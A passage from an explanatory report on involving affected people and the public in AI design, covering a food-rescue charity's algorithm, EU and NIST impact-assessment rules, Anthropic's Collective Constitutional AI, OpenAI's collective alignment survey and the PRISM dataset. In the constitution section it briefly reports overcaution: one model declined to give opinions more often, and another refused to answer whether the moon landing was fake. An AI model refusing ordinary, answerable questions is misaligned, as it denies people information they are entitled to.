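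The test was also a simulation. It accounted for opening hours and the types of food each organisation accepted, but it could not show whether volunteers would agree to the trips or whether dispatchers would follow the recommendations. The charity planned to show dispatchers the top 12 organisations and let them choose. Nearly all participants liked this, because dispatchers know things that the algorithm doesn't take into account, such as which organisation loves peaches and bakes pies with them. But if dispatchers kept choosing familiar organisations from the 12, some of the old imbalance could return.

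The charity and the researchers made several decisions themselves. The charity had decided to use an algorithm and would keep the final say over each donation. The researchers decided which groups could take part, which factors the models could use and how to combine the votes. For example, they left out the type of organisation to stop participants from favouring or rejecting recipients because of assumptions about their clients' race, age or gender. They asked what participants thought of the Borda count, and the response was favourable, but three participants struggled to think of any alternative. One said he was "okay with it" for that reason. Explaining two or three voting rules, with an example where each gives a different winner, would have made this approval more meaningful.

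### Reporting back

People who give their time should learn what the organisers did with their answers. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier research found that this is one of the steps public bodies are least likely to take. A useful report would list each main suggestion, whether the organisers accepted it and, if not, why. If participants see the report before the design is final, they can also point out misunderstandings.

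412 Food Rescue's software produces part of this report automatically. Beside each recommended organisation, it shows the total score and the average ranking from each group's models. Lee and colleagues also showed participants the average model for every group. Eight participants were reassured to find that others shared their basic principles. Staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but learned that the volunteers' models varied and that some gave recipients' needs equal weight. Staff also found that they disagreed with each other about whether to favour larger or medium-sized organisations.

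Openness can also reduce trust. One volunteer who had given high priority to poverty and access to food trusted the charity less after seeing how little weight its staff gave them. Her reaction was reasonable, and the charity could respond to it only because she knew about the difference, which an organiser might have been tempted to hide. She still considered the algorithm fair because people had created it together.

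Reporting to participants should continue after the researchers leave. Three of the five people Kim and colleagues interviewed said that algorithms they had built for non-profits were no longer in use. In some cases the non-profit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. Participants would want to know this, especially if they had been asked to accept a compromise that no longer applied.

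### Complaints and redress after launch

Consultation before launch can't reveal every problem, so people also need a way to challenge a system in use. Suppose a pantry stops receiving food because someone entered its opening hours wrongly. Its manager has to know that an algorithm recommends which pantries receive food. The manager also has to know whom to contact and when to expect a reply. The person who answers must be able to see and correct the record. To make up for the missed food, the charity might also put the pantry first in line for the next suitable donation.

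It helps to separate individual complaints from objections to the policy. A dispatcher can correct a pantry's opening hours the same day. But if a pantry argues that the algorithm gives too little weight to poverty, the charity should take the question back to the participants or their successors, because changing the weight would affect every other organisation.

Organisers can't judge how well a system works from complaints alone. The 412 Food Rescue staff member who had misjudged the volunteers suggested why: "I think you end up hearing from the people who care". Volunteers who disliked long drives had complained, while those who didn't mind had no reason to get in touch. Clients of a neglected pantry may never complain, because they don't know about the food they missed. The charity would need to check regularly which organisations and neighbourhoods had received little food, and ask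 them about it.

### What the law requires and what official guidance recommends

An impact assessment is a structured written inquiry into whom a system may harm and how. Three well-known official texts cover these assessments, but they give affected people different roles, and only one creates a legal duty for the organisation using the AI.

| Text | Who should use it | What it provides for | Legal force |
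|---|---|---|---|
| Article 27 of the EU's AI Act | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, when the system counts as high-risk | A fundamental-rights assessment before first use | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
| HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe | Governments and organisations assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | A full method, including a stakeholder engagement process | Guidance |
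| *AI Risk Management Framework*, from NIST, the US standards agency | Any organisation that designs, develops or uses AI | Outcomes to aim for, including feedback from affected communities | Voluntary |

Under Article 27, the organisation must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system is likely to affect, and what harm they could suffer. It must also set out how people will oversee the system and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. It must then report the results to the national authority. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed it.

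The article does not require the organisation to speak to anyone in the groups it lists. Only the act's introductory text, which explains the law but creates no duties, says that organisations could involve representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society when they gather information. In similar cases, an organisation may rely on an earlier assessment. A town could therefore comply by identifying families on benefits as an affected group and reusing another assessment, without consulting any local families. The act separately requires employers to inform workers and their representatives, but not to consult them, before using a high-risk system at work.

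HUDERIA comes much closer to the procedure above. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted it in November 2024. An assessor first studies the context to see how serious the risks might be and how much further work they justify. The team then identifies the stakeholders, considers how its own background may limit what it notices, and decides why and how to consult people. What they say helps the assessor judge the risks and plan how to reduce them. The plan also includes a route to remedies for people the system harms. Countries that ratify the Council's convention on AI must ensure that risk assessments consider the views of affected people "where appropriate", but they don't have to use HUDERIA.

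In its 2023 framework, NIST advises organisations to collect and use feedback from people outside the development team, and to give users and affected communities a way to report problems and appeal against results. It also advises managers to decide whether a project should go ahead. Organisations can choose how much of this advice to follow, unless a contract or law requires them to do more.

None of these texts would have required 412 Food Rescue to consult anyone. The charity is American, and even in the EU its tool would probably not count as high-risk, because it chooses between organisations and does not assess individuals. The charity gave its stakeholders a weighted vote anyway. An EU city that used AI to decide which families qualified for food aid would probably have to carry out the assessment under Article 27, but it could meet that duty with a document its own staff had written.

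## How is the public consulted about general-purpose models?

412 Food Rescue could work out whom its algorithm would affect, even though it left some of them out. Developers of general-purpose models can't, because nobody can list all the uses of such a model in advance. Instead, developers and researchers have asked groups of 1,000 to 1,500 people how a chatbot should behave. One exercise produced a complete set of rules that could be used to train a working model, and another led to a small change in a company's rulebook. In each case, the organisers decided what to do with the answers, and participants could not reject the outcome.

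### Why a general model has no fixed affected group

A general-purpose model affects people through its particular uses. Suppose a clinic uses a language model to write up appointments, a school uses the same model to mark essays, and a bank uses it to review loan applications. Patients need accurate notes about their medicines, pupils need fair marks, and borrowers need to know why the bank refused them. Another firm may later find a use that the model's developer never considered, and the developer can't consult the people affected by that use in advance.

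In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Gray and colleagues (2024) reviewed attempts to involve people anyway. (A foundation model is a large general model that other organisations adapt for their own purposes.) They judged each approach by Delgado and colleagues' four questions about participation.

| Approach | What people do | Level of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Paid workers compare a model's answers | Consultation on all four questions |
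| Public rules | Members of the public vote on principles or discuss them | Inclusion in the purpose and the choice of people, but only consultation in what they can influence and how |
| Red-teaming | Outside experts attack a model to find flaws | Between consultation and inclusion |
| Work in one field | People in a field such as maternal health discuss its risks | Mostly inclusion, with a few experiments that went further |

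Hardly any of these projects reached collaboration, where participants help create the options, and none reached ownership. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling" and give two reasons for it.

A few large companies control general-purpose models, and they have little to gain from sharing that control. They answer to shareholders, and big technology firms have long maintained that they are not liable for what people do with their products. Setting up a community advisory board also gives critics a platform and may attract regulators' attention.

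The other reason is that people know most about their own circumstances, while a general model needs rules that apply everywhere. Suresh and colleagues give the example of a high-school teacher, who could say a great deal about the risks of an AI tutor in her classroom. Her experience helps much less if a developer asks her whether it matters more for a model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

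The argument about companies depends on current arrangements, which a law could change by requiring developers to share some decisions. The argument about generality would apply even if a university or a government built the model, but it applies more to some questions than to others. For example, most people can say whether a chatbot should admit to being a machine without knowing where anyone will use it.

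### Moving decisions to a particular field

Suresh and colleagues propose adding two layers on top of the general model, which they call the "foundation". The "subfloor" consists of data, tests and rules shared by organisations in one field, such as health care. The "surface" is a single tool in a single place.

One example is software that listens to medical appointments and writes notes. It has to understand many accents and dialects without making medical errors or repeating stereotypes, and one clinic would rarely have enough recordings to check this. At the subfloor, patient organisations could each collect speech from their own communities and say which dangers matter most to them. An organisation in a mainly Black area might ask Black midwives what could go wrong in maternity care. The organisations could then pool their recordings, use them to further train a shared version of the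 model, and test it regularly for the dangers they had named. At the surface, patients and staff at each hospital would decide whether they wanted the tool.

The subfloor could also give people some influence over the general model. A single journalist can't stop a developer from training on her articles, but a media union could negotiate a licence and payment for all its members. Suresh and colleagues took this idea partly from UbuntuAI, an experimental project in which African artists contribute to a shared dataset that developers would pay to use.

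Under the proposal, people would decide about things they understand and could turn a tool down, which is a great advantage. However, the case studies are hypothetical. Patient organisations would need money and technical staff, and the shared model would still inherit flaws from a foundation model they didn't build. It would also do little for people who use a general chatbot at home. For them, the developer's default rules matter most, and companies have begun to consult the public about those rules.

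### Writing a constitution with 1,000 Americans

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public input into technology, asked Americans to write rules for a chatbot. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on principles the public supplied.

Developers have involved the public through Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles, or constitution. During training, a model compares two possible responses and chooses the one that better fits a principle. Developers use these choices to teach the model which responses to give. Members of the public can therefore influence training by writing a one-sentence principle instead of judging thousands of responses.

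The researchers first recruited 1,002 adults who matched the American population in age, gender, income and location. They could not match for race because the survey company did not track it. They also invited only people who said they had recently read news about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Earlier trials without this filter had attracted more spam.

The filter probably left the sample with too many people who were already interested in AI and too few of those whom AI might affect without their noticing. Huang and colleagues thought it would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than having both read about AI and talked about it in the past month.

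Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements by choosing "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They could add their own statements after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed or rewrote unsuitable statements, which left 275. From these, they kept the ones with the most agreement across groups of participants, merged duplicates and turned each idea into an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful."

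Finally, the researchers trained one model on this "Public" constitution and another on the "Standard" constitution, which Anthropic had published and used for its Claude models. The training was otherwise the same, so they could attribute differences between the models to the constitutions.

### How Polis scores agreement across groups

Polis places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then uses a clustering method to divide them into groups. In this exercise it found two groups, one with about two-thirds of the participants.

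For each group, Polis estimates the chance that a randomly chosen member would agree with a statement. It then multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project, which makes Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that adding 1 to the agree votes and 2 to the total votes gives a statement with no votes an estimate of one half. It also stops a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If one person votes on a statement and agrees, the estimate is 2/3 rather than 100%.

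Suppose there is a group of 100 voters and another of 40, and everyone votes on two statements:

| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in the larger group | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Agreement in the smaller group | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Total support | 100 of 140 (71%) | 90 of 140 (64%) |
| Estimate for the larger group | 81/102 = 0.79 | 61/102 = 0.60 |
| Estimate for the smaller group | 21/42 = 0.50 | 31/42 = 0.74 |
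| Polis score | 0.40 | 0.44 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but Statement 2 scores higher because a majority of each group supports it, while the smaller group is evenly split on Statement 1. Multiplying the groups' levels of agreement gives even a small group a strong influence over the result, since low agreement in one group lowers the score.

Neither statement would have entered the Public constitution, where the lowest successful score was 0.723. If the two groups agreed equally, a statement needed about 85% agreement in each to reach that score (0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72). The principles that passed therefore had far more support than a bare majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as "a kind of rule by the majority".

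The score still doesn't protect a minority that Polis hasn't identified as a group. Polis groups people by how they vote on all the statements, not by how a particular rule could affect them. Suppose a rule would make a chatbot harder for disabled people to use, and they make up 10% of each of two groups. If they all vote against the rule and everyone else votes for it, it scores about 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81, and passes easily.

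A statement's score also depends on the number of groups. With 90% agreement in every group, a statement scores 0.81 if there are two groups but only 0.59 if there are five. The Computational Democracy Project warns that the score can vary significantly with the choice of groups, so a technical choice about clustering can determine which principles are kept.

### What the public's principles changed

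About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The Public constitution focused more on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, and it included flexibility towards people with disabilities. It also mostly described good behaviour to aim for, while the Standard constitution focused more on behaviour to avoid.

Huang and colleagues compared the models on several tests:

| Test | Public model | Standard model |
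|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The human ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a larger gap between scores means that one side wins more often. The 22-point gap in harmlessness, if real, is small, since it means that people would prefer the Standard model about 53% of the time. (The paper's table labels this row "harmfulness", but its text treats higher scores as more harmless.) Huang and colleagues describe the models as equivalent on these ratings, although they say the difference in harmlessness just reached statistical significance.

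The Public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of the BBQ test. Some BBQ questions don't give enough information to answer, and researchers check whether the model relies on a stereotype. For example, a question might describe two people, one of them disabled, and ask which was bad at the job. The reduction in bias was comparatively large for disability, which fits the model's constitution.

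This is encouraging, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution. Because the same two models produced all the answers, the results in the nine categories aren't independent. If they were, and the constitutions made no difference, a given model would have a 1 in 512 chance of doing better in all nine. The Public model also declined to give opinions more often, and a model that readily answers "can't tell" will do well on questions that don't provide enough information to answer, so part of the improvement may reflect greater caution rather than less underlying bias.

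Huang and colleagues compared the models' answers to political questions with those of Americans in opinion surveys. Neither model leaned further left or right than the other. The Public model's answers were slightly less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, with scores two to three percentage points lower. The researchers think this is because it refused to take a side more often. They found the opposite on questions that evidence could settle. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the Public model explained why scientists think it was real, while the Standard model refused to answer.

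None of these tests directly measured how well a model followed its constitution. The raters also came from a different platform than the participants who wrote the principles, so nobody knows whether those participants would have preferred the model trained on them.

### Decisions the researchers made

Huang and colleagues list many points where they had to use their own judgement, and several could have affected the outcome:

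| Decision | What they chose | How it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Examples to start the voting | 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by the Standard constitution | The examples may explain some of the overlap between the constitutions |
| Relevance | They removed proposals that training on a constitution could not carry out, such as reporting illegal activity | A proposal can be impractical for one chatbot but important for later systems |
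| Length | 95 ideas, the same number as in the Standard constitution | A shorter list would have required more agreement |
| Weight | Every principle counted equally | A rule about friendliness mattered as much as one about violence |
| Conflicts | The model had to resolve them | Participants never said whether honesty should outweigh kindness |

The researchers gave participants 21 example statements because people in earlier trials without examples were confused and proposed off-topic rules. They doubt that the examples made much difference, because participants voted on 275 statements in total. They chose 95 ideas partly to make the training more likely to work, and published the votes so that others could try a different cut-off.

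The most important of these decisions is probably how the model handles conflicts between principles. Almost everyone can support being honest and being kind, so both principles score well, but they conflict when a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan and asks for encouragement. Suresh and colleagues similarly criticise Anthropic's developers for keeping principles with high agreement and dropping controversial ones, such as whether a model should put individual or collective good first. That seems sensible for a first experiment, but it gave the public the least influence over the questions that divided people most.

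### What OpenAI asked, and what it did with the answers

OpenAI has a rulebook, the Model Spec, for how its models should behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said that about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules in pilot studies. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a further exercise with about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

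Each participant, without reading the Model Spec, saw between five and 20 prompts on subjects where people might disagree about the best answer. For every prompt, they ranked four responses and explained their ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to cover a realistic range of opinions, and the fourth came from its GPT-4o model. Participants also scored OpenAI's criteria for a good response and wrote some of their own.

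Asking people to compare replies partly addresses Suresh and colleagues' objection to abstract questions. Participants could say which of four replies to the same political request was best without deciding what "objectivity" means. But OpenAI chose the prompts, so participants could not raise problems it had overlooked.

OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement on pairs of responses, random rankings would have scored 50%. Agreement also doesn't necessarily show that people support the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how its model interpreted the rules, so the model might have agreed with people even where the Spec was vague.

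Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

OpenAI used two methods to turn disagreements into proposed changes. In one, a model looked for patterns in the rankings, suggested new wording and tested whether that wording would bring the Spec closer to people's choices. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked them against participants' explanations. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But the automated method could handle far more participants.

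Staff then reviewed the proposals. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) give matching summaries of the main results:

| Subject | What happened | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive political content for a broad audience | OpenAI clarified that the Spec allows it, whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns | The old wording was ambiguous |
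| Political content tailored to particular people | OpenAI refused, although many participants wanted more of it | It could allow political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for adults | OpenAI postponed it, although many participants supported it | It needed more research and better safeguards |

OpenAI had a good reason to refuse tailored political content. A participant who reads one letter written to persuade one voter may see nothing wrong with it, but can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million such letters. Still, the change on political content that OpenAI accepted only clarified its existing rules. OpenAI says that changes to rules higher in the Spec's order of authority are less likely to succeed, so participants had the least influence over the most fundamental rules. OpenAI also did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what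 they had meant.

OpenAI's later decisions about erotica depended little on the survey. In October 2025 the company said it would allow erotic content. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in Fortune that its chief executive, Sam Altman, answered critics by saying that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world". By March 2026 the company was backing away from the plan. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) reported that it had run into technical problems in testing and wanted to concentrate on products for businesses. Those may be good reasons, but the company weighed them itself, months after the survey.

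### Do people in different countries want different chatbots?

Anthropic consulted only Americans, and OpenAI looked mainly for preferences that participants shared. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) looked for disagreement instead. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to represent the British and American populations.

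Each participant answered a survey and was asked to hold six conversations with chatbots. Two could be about anything, two were about something the person valued, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four models, drawn from a pool of 21, answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect" and continued the conversation with their favourite. The survey let the researchers connect every rating to the person's background and stated values.

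People agreed most on the importance of factual accuracy, fluent writing and helpfulness, which received average scores of 86 to 89 on a scale from 0 to 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which averaged 54 with a wide spread. The agreement on basic qualities may help explain why consultations that look for consensus find so much of it.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them and on the subject of the conversation. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places among people from Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among people from Africa. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in ordinary ones, while the opposite was true of Claude 2.

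These rankings are now mainly of historical interest, since the study tested models available in late 2023. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the order of the top models changed considerably, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. Style also affected the ratings, since people marked down answers that refused to engage and slightly preferred longer ones, whatever their values.

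An experiment with the same data shows more clearly why it matters whom a company asks. Kirk and colleagues imagined a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew many such groups at random from the British and American samples, let each pick its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited the whole population.

Small groups were more likely to choose a model that others disliked. Groups made up only of men tended to choose worse for everyone else. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people seemed to do slightly better for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100. But their choices were worse for people who were not white, which a developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have missed.

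No model pleased everyone. When the model most popular among Americans was one of the four giving opening answers, American participants chose it as their favourite only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. A company that wants to respect these differences could offer several sets of defaults, which OpenAI mentions as a future possibility.

PRISM also has gaps. All its participants spoke English and found the work through an online platform, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. OpenAI required people to read English, which created a similar gap. Neither exercise provides much evidence of what people want from a chatbot in Amharic or Bengali.

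### Public involvement in 2026

Some consultations have since become larger and more permanent. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Rose, a former Meta employee, describes public discussions that Meta organised with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab. These have grown into a consortium of several companies that asks people around the world how to design AI. The Collective Intelligence Project runs its own consultations, called Alignment Assemblies. Rose also lists exercises outside the companies, including a civic assembly on AI in Snohomish, Washington, and panels in Utah.

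It is harder to find the public's influence in the rules that models follow today. OpenAI says it keeps revising the Model Spec, and names collective alignment as one way for the public to give feedback. So members of the public have had a small, documented part in that rulebook. It is unclear whether they had any part in Claude's current constitution. When Rose gave an example in June 2026 of Anthropic's work with the public, he chose Collective Constitutional AI, then almost three years old. That experiment showed that Americans could supply principles for a working model, but it is not evidence that they supplied the ones Claude now follows.

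### Who set the questions, and who could refuse the result?

The exercises gave people different kinds of control:

| Exercise | Who set the questions | Who decided what to do with the answers | What participants could refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants wrote most of the statements, after researchers had supplied examples | The researchers, including Anthropic staff | Individual statements, by voting against them |
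| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI, though people could add criteria of their own | OpenAI's internal reviewers | Nothing |
| PRISM | Participants, within three broad kinds of conversation | Anyone who used the published data | Nothing, since the study did not change a model |
| Suresh and colleagues' proposal for clinics | Patients, staff and local organisations | The same people, together with the clinic | The tool itself |

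Participants in Collective Constitutional AI had the most power of the three groups that took part in a real exercise. A statement failed if more than about 28% of one Polis group did not agree with it, even if everyone in the other group supported it. But the participants never voted on the finished constitution and could not ask the researchers to retrain the model if they disliked its behavior.

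There are good reasons to leave the final decision with the developer, but they don't justify giving participants no further role after they respond. Nobody elected the 1,000 participants, they spent perhaps an hour on the task, and they won't be held responsible for any harm. A company may also know about dangers that it can't safely describe to them.

A developer could, for example, show participants the old and new wording of each rule and ask whether the change reflects what they meant. OpenAI already had the participants, their original explanations and the wording, so this would have taken little work compared with the rest of the project. A developer could also let a second, independent sample vote on the whole document, and promise to publish its reasons if it overrode the result.

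Rose suggests a more permanent "People's Constitutional AI Council" that could move the public's role from giving input towards oversight. For oversight, the council would need the power to delay or reject changes to a model's rules. Otherwise it could only advise the company, as participants in the earlier exercises did.

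## Does involving affected people change what is built?

Involving affected people sometimes changes a design, and campaigners have occasionally stopped a system altogether. A company can also change its plans because of what people tell it while keeping the final say. But nobody has shown that participation usually reduces harm. Studies of companies suggest that most consult users and customers, usually after managers have made the main decisions.

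### Four results that are easy to confuse

People who call a participatory project a success may mean that participants were satisfied, that the design changed, that the system did less harm, or that the public had better reason to accept it. A project can achieve some of these without the others. Suppose a council asks tenants about software that ranks repair requests. The tenants might enjoy the workshop even though the council changes nothing. Or the council might redesign the request form as they suggest, while the software keeps ranking requests from the same buildings too low.

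| Result | How to measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied participants | Ask everyone who took part, including those who left early | Common, but mostly from people who stayed |
| A changed design | Compare the plans before and after, with a reason for each change | Good for a few projects |
| Less harm | Compare similar projects with and without participation after launch | Very little |
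| Legitimacy | Ask whether people outside the project accept the decision, and whether they have good reason to | Little, and mostly indirect |

Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure. In their Ukrainian workshops, Makovska and colleagues asked whether their method was easy to use, whether it produced a technically correct data model and whether participants came to see the subject differently. These are sensible questions about a new method, but the answers can't show whether a finished system would treat anyone better.

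There is better evidence that designs change. Participants gave 412 Food Rescue's algorithm a preference for poorer areas, and a model trained on the American public's principles behaved somewhat differently from one trained on Anthropic's. In Wikinsert, one of the Scandinavian case studies in *Participatory AI* (2025), discussion with participants led to a decision against automation, so the developers avoided building features that nobody wanted. But participants' influence was often superficial. In at least one of the cases, researchers chose the AI methods alone and involved participants only in designing the interfaces.

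Establishing whether participation reduces harm is much harder. Organisations that involve people may also be more careful in other ways, so if their projects cause less harm, participation may not be the reason. A government that funds 40 similar projects could test this by paying for participation in 20 of them, chosen at random, and comparing errors and complaints between the two groups a year after launch. None of the studies discussed here did anything like this.

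In Allegheny County, software scores reports of child neglect. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) cites an independent analysis which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation. Staff who used their own judgement reduced the disparity to 9%. People can therefore change a system's effects, but these staff had authority over individual cases, which no consulted parent had.

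The evidence on legitimacy is mostly indirect. *An Uncommon Task* (2022) describes an unusually close collaboration between AI developers and legal experts on software that does part of lawyers' document review. Influential judges and litigators accepted the software early. Their involvement may have helped, but one case can't prove it, and the people whose lawsuits depended on the software may have felt differently. People can also accept an unfair system because they don't know how it works, so acceptance alone doesn't make a decision legitimate.

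### What companies do

In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared official advice with commercial practice. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups but no companies. Twenty-six of the organisations hoped that participation would give people affected by AI more power over decisions.

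The researchers then surveyed 130 people who develop AI commercially and interviewed ten of them. Most survey questions were about one system the respondent had worked on, which is a better guide to practice than general opinions. When asked why they involved other people, 58% chose understanding those people's needs and 48% chose making the system easier to use. Only 11% chose giving some control to the people affected.

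The people they involved reflected these priorities. Typical users took part in 58% of cases. Of the respondents, 32% said their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11% involved any of those people. Similarly, 28% said their system affected the general public, but only 4% involved members of the public. So the public was involved in at most about one in seven of the systems that affected it.

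Kallina and her co-authors also report that developers were not significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected the system to affect it. But only about five respondents had involved the public, so the test could have detected only a very large difference.

Most companies asked for outside views late, usually by having people try a prototype or test how easy a product was to use. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose together with users or affected people. Three had used outside views to check a purpose that managers had already chosen. Eight said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with commercial interests, and one described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want".

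The sample was mostly British and male. The invitation mentioned the subject, so many respondents were probably more interested in it than other developers are. Practice elsewhere could therefore be worse. But 99 respondents came from Prolific, and the researchers had to rely partly on their word that they worked in AI.

*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in companies that develop AI. Between September 2022 and January 2023, the researchers interviewed 12 people, nine of whom worked for such companies. The interviewees could name many methods, from citizens' juries to cooperatives, but few could describe using one. They most often mentioned consulting outside experts about a product. The paper concludes that public participation gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

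The interviewees blamed cost, lack of training and confusion over whose job it was. One recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Each study contains only one such story, but the similarity between them is worrying because a company that keeps asking until it hears what it wants won't learn what participants think.

*Going public* may have missed some projects, because staff could have been reluctant to discuss confidential work. It also came before Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public about their models' rules. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that since 2023 more studies have described companies actively involving users in work on responsible AI. Companies may be doing this more, or researchers may be looking harder for it. But the outsiders who appear most often in that research are users, experts and data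 annotators, so there is little sign that companies have begun to involve people who don't use a product but are affected by it.

The documents of projects with a public purpose describe more ambitious participation. *Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) mapped 131 projects, mainly in public, civic and humanitarian work. People took part in defining the problem in 85 projects, in governance in 72 and in evaluation in 57, but in model training in only 16 and in model development in 9. Only a few of the projects that Delgado and colleagues reviewed let people influence a system's purpose. Much of the difference probably comes from selection, because Mushkani included only projects that documented some way for people to influence decisions. The map shows where people could have had influence, but it doesn't measure how often they changed anything.

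### Consultation as cover

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation involves people mainly to make a system look acceptable. It resembles the "human-washing" of research, but here the organisation may use people's involvement to justify a decision that harms them. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, such as labelling data; as consultation, such as a single focus group; and as justice. For Suresh and colleagues, participation as justice is a lasting relationship that benefits both sides, in which communities help decide whether to build a model at all. An organisation misleads the public when it pays for data labels or holds one focus group and then claims to have shared power.

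Allegheny County's documents show how hard it can be to tell whether involving people changed a project. Pandey and Saxena quote a county information sheet that called community engagement a priority and counted six meetings about the project, but didn't record what anyone said at them. A separate evaluation listed staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge among those consulted. None of the documents Pandey and Saxena examined listed a family as a participant. Families may still have attended, but the documents don't show what they wanted or whether the county agreed.

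Pandey and Saxena call this problem the "legibility trap". Officials record participation in categories that are easy to count, such as meetings and comments, but don't have a category for the view that a system should not exist. A parent who says that poverty isn't child neglect may appear in the record as one more person who gave feedback. The study covers 22 documents from three places, which Pandey and Saxena chose to illustrate different forms of the problem, so it can't show how common the problem is.

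Defenders of participation can answer that sham consultation is a reason to give people firmer rights, not to stop consulting them. Kallina and her co-authors suggest a law requiring developers to report, at the start of a project, how they agreed on its purpose with affected communities. Pandey and Saxena expect organisations to satisfy such duties with paperwork. Their objection to a duty to report is fair, but a duty to obtain someone's approval would be harder to satisfy that way.

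### Work without pay or control

Involvement can improve a product without giving anything back to the people who helped. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) write that large American companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Some of the products improved, but the workers were very unlikely to gain power. Some writers now also call it participation when a company trains a model on what people post online, but Birhane and colleagues object that people can't participate in something without knowing about it. Some researchers also try to persuade participants. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review that found numerous projects trying to "fix" participants' opinions.

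Paying participants addresses the complaint about free labour, but a company can still use them for its own ends. A well-paid adviser can lend respectability to a plan she had no power to change. People have more power if they control something the developer needs. Mushkani mentions language projects in which Indigenous communities decide how others may use their data. That control gives a small community bargaining power, provided the developer can't get similar recordings elsewhere.

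### Knowledge, volunteers and delay

Most people can't judge which of two training methods is better, but they often don't need to. A disabled parent can object to a score based on disability data without knowing how the software calculates it. But technical choices, such as the Borda count in preference learning, can conceal choices about values, so somebody has to explain those values choices.

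*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) suggests also involving organisations that already act on behalf of affected people, such as charities and the ombudsmen who investigate complaints against public bodies. They can build expertise over many cases, but may have their own priorities. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes recording who contributed what, and in what role, so that nobody mistakes a spokesperson for an affected person.

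Another objection is that volunteers are rarely typical. Kim and colleagues cite an interview study in which 70% of practitioners said their samples were not inclusive enough. This is a serious problem if organisers use a vote to decide what a whole community wants, but less serious if they are only looking for faults. If nobody volunteered, developers would usually decide, and they may represent the affected people even less well.

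Critics also complain that involving people causes delay. *Participatory AI* argues that early involvement makes up for the time it takes by preventing later resistance and repeated work. This is plausible, but it depends on how often consultation prevents a mistake. Suppose consultation takes four weeks, and a project without it has a 20% chance of needing a 30-week redesign. Consultation would save six weeks on average if it always prevented the redesign, but only three, less than it takes, if it worked half the time. Some delay may still be worthwhile, because the developer does the waiting while other people would suffer the harm.

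### When the facts are secret

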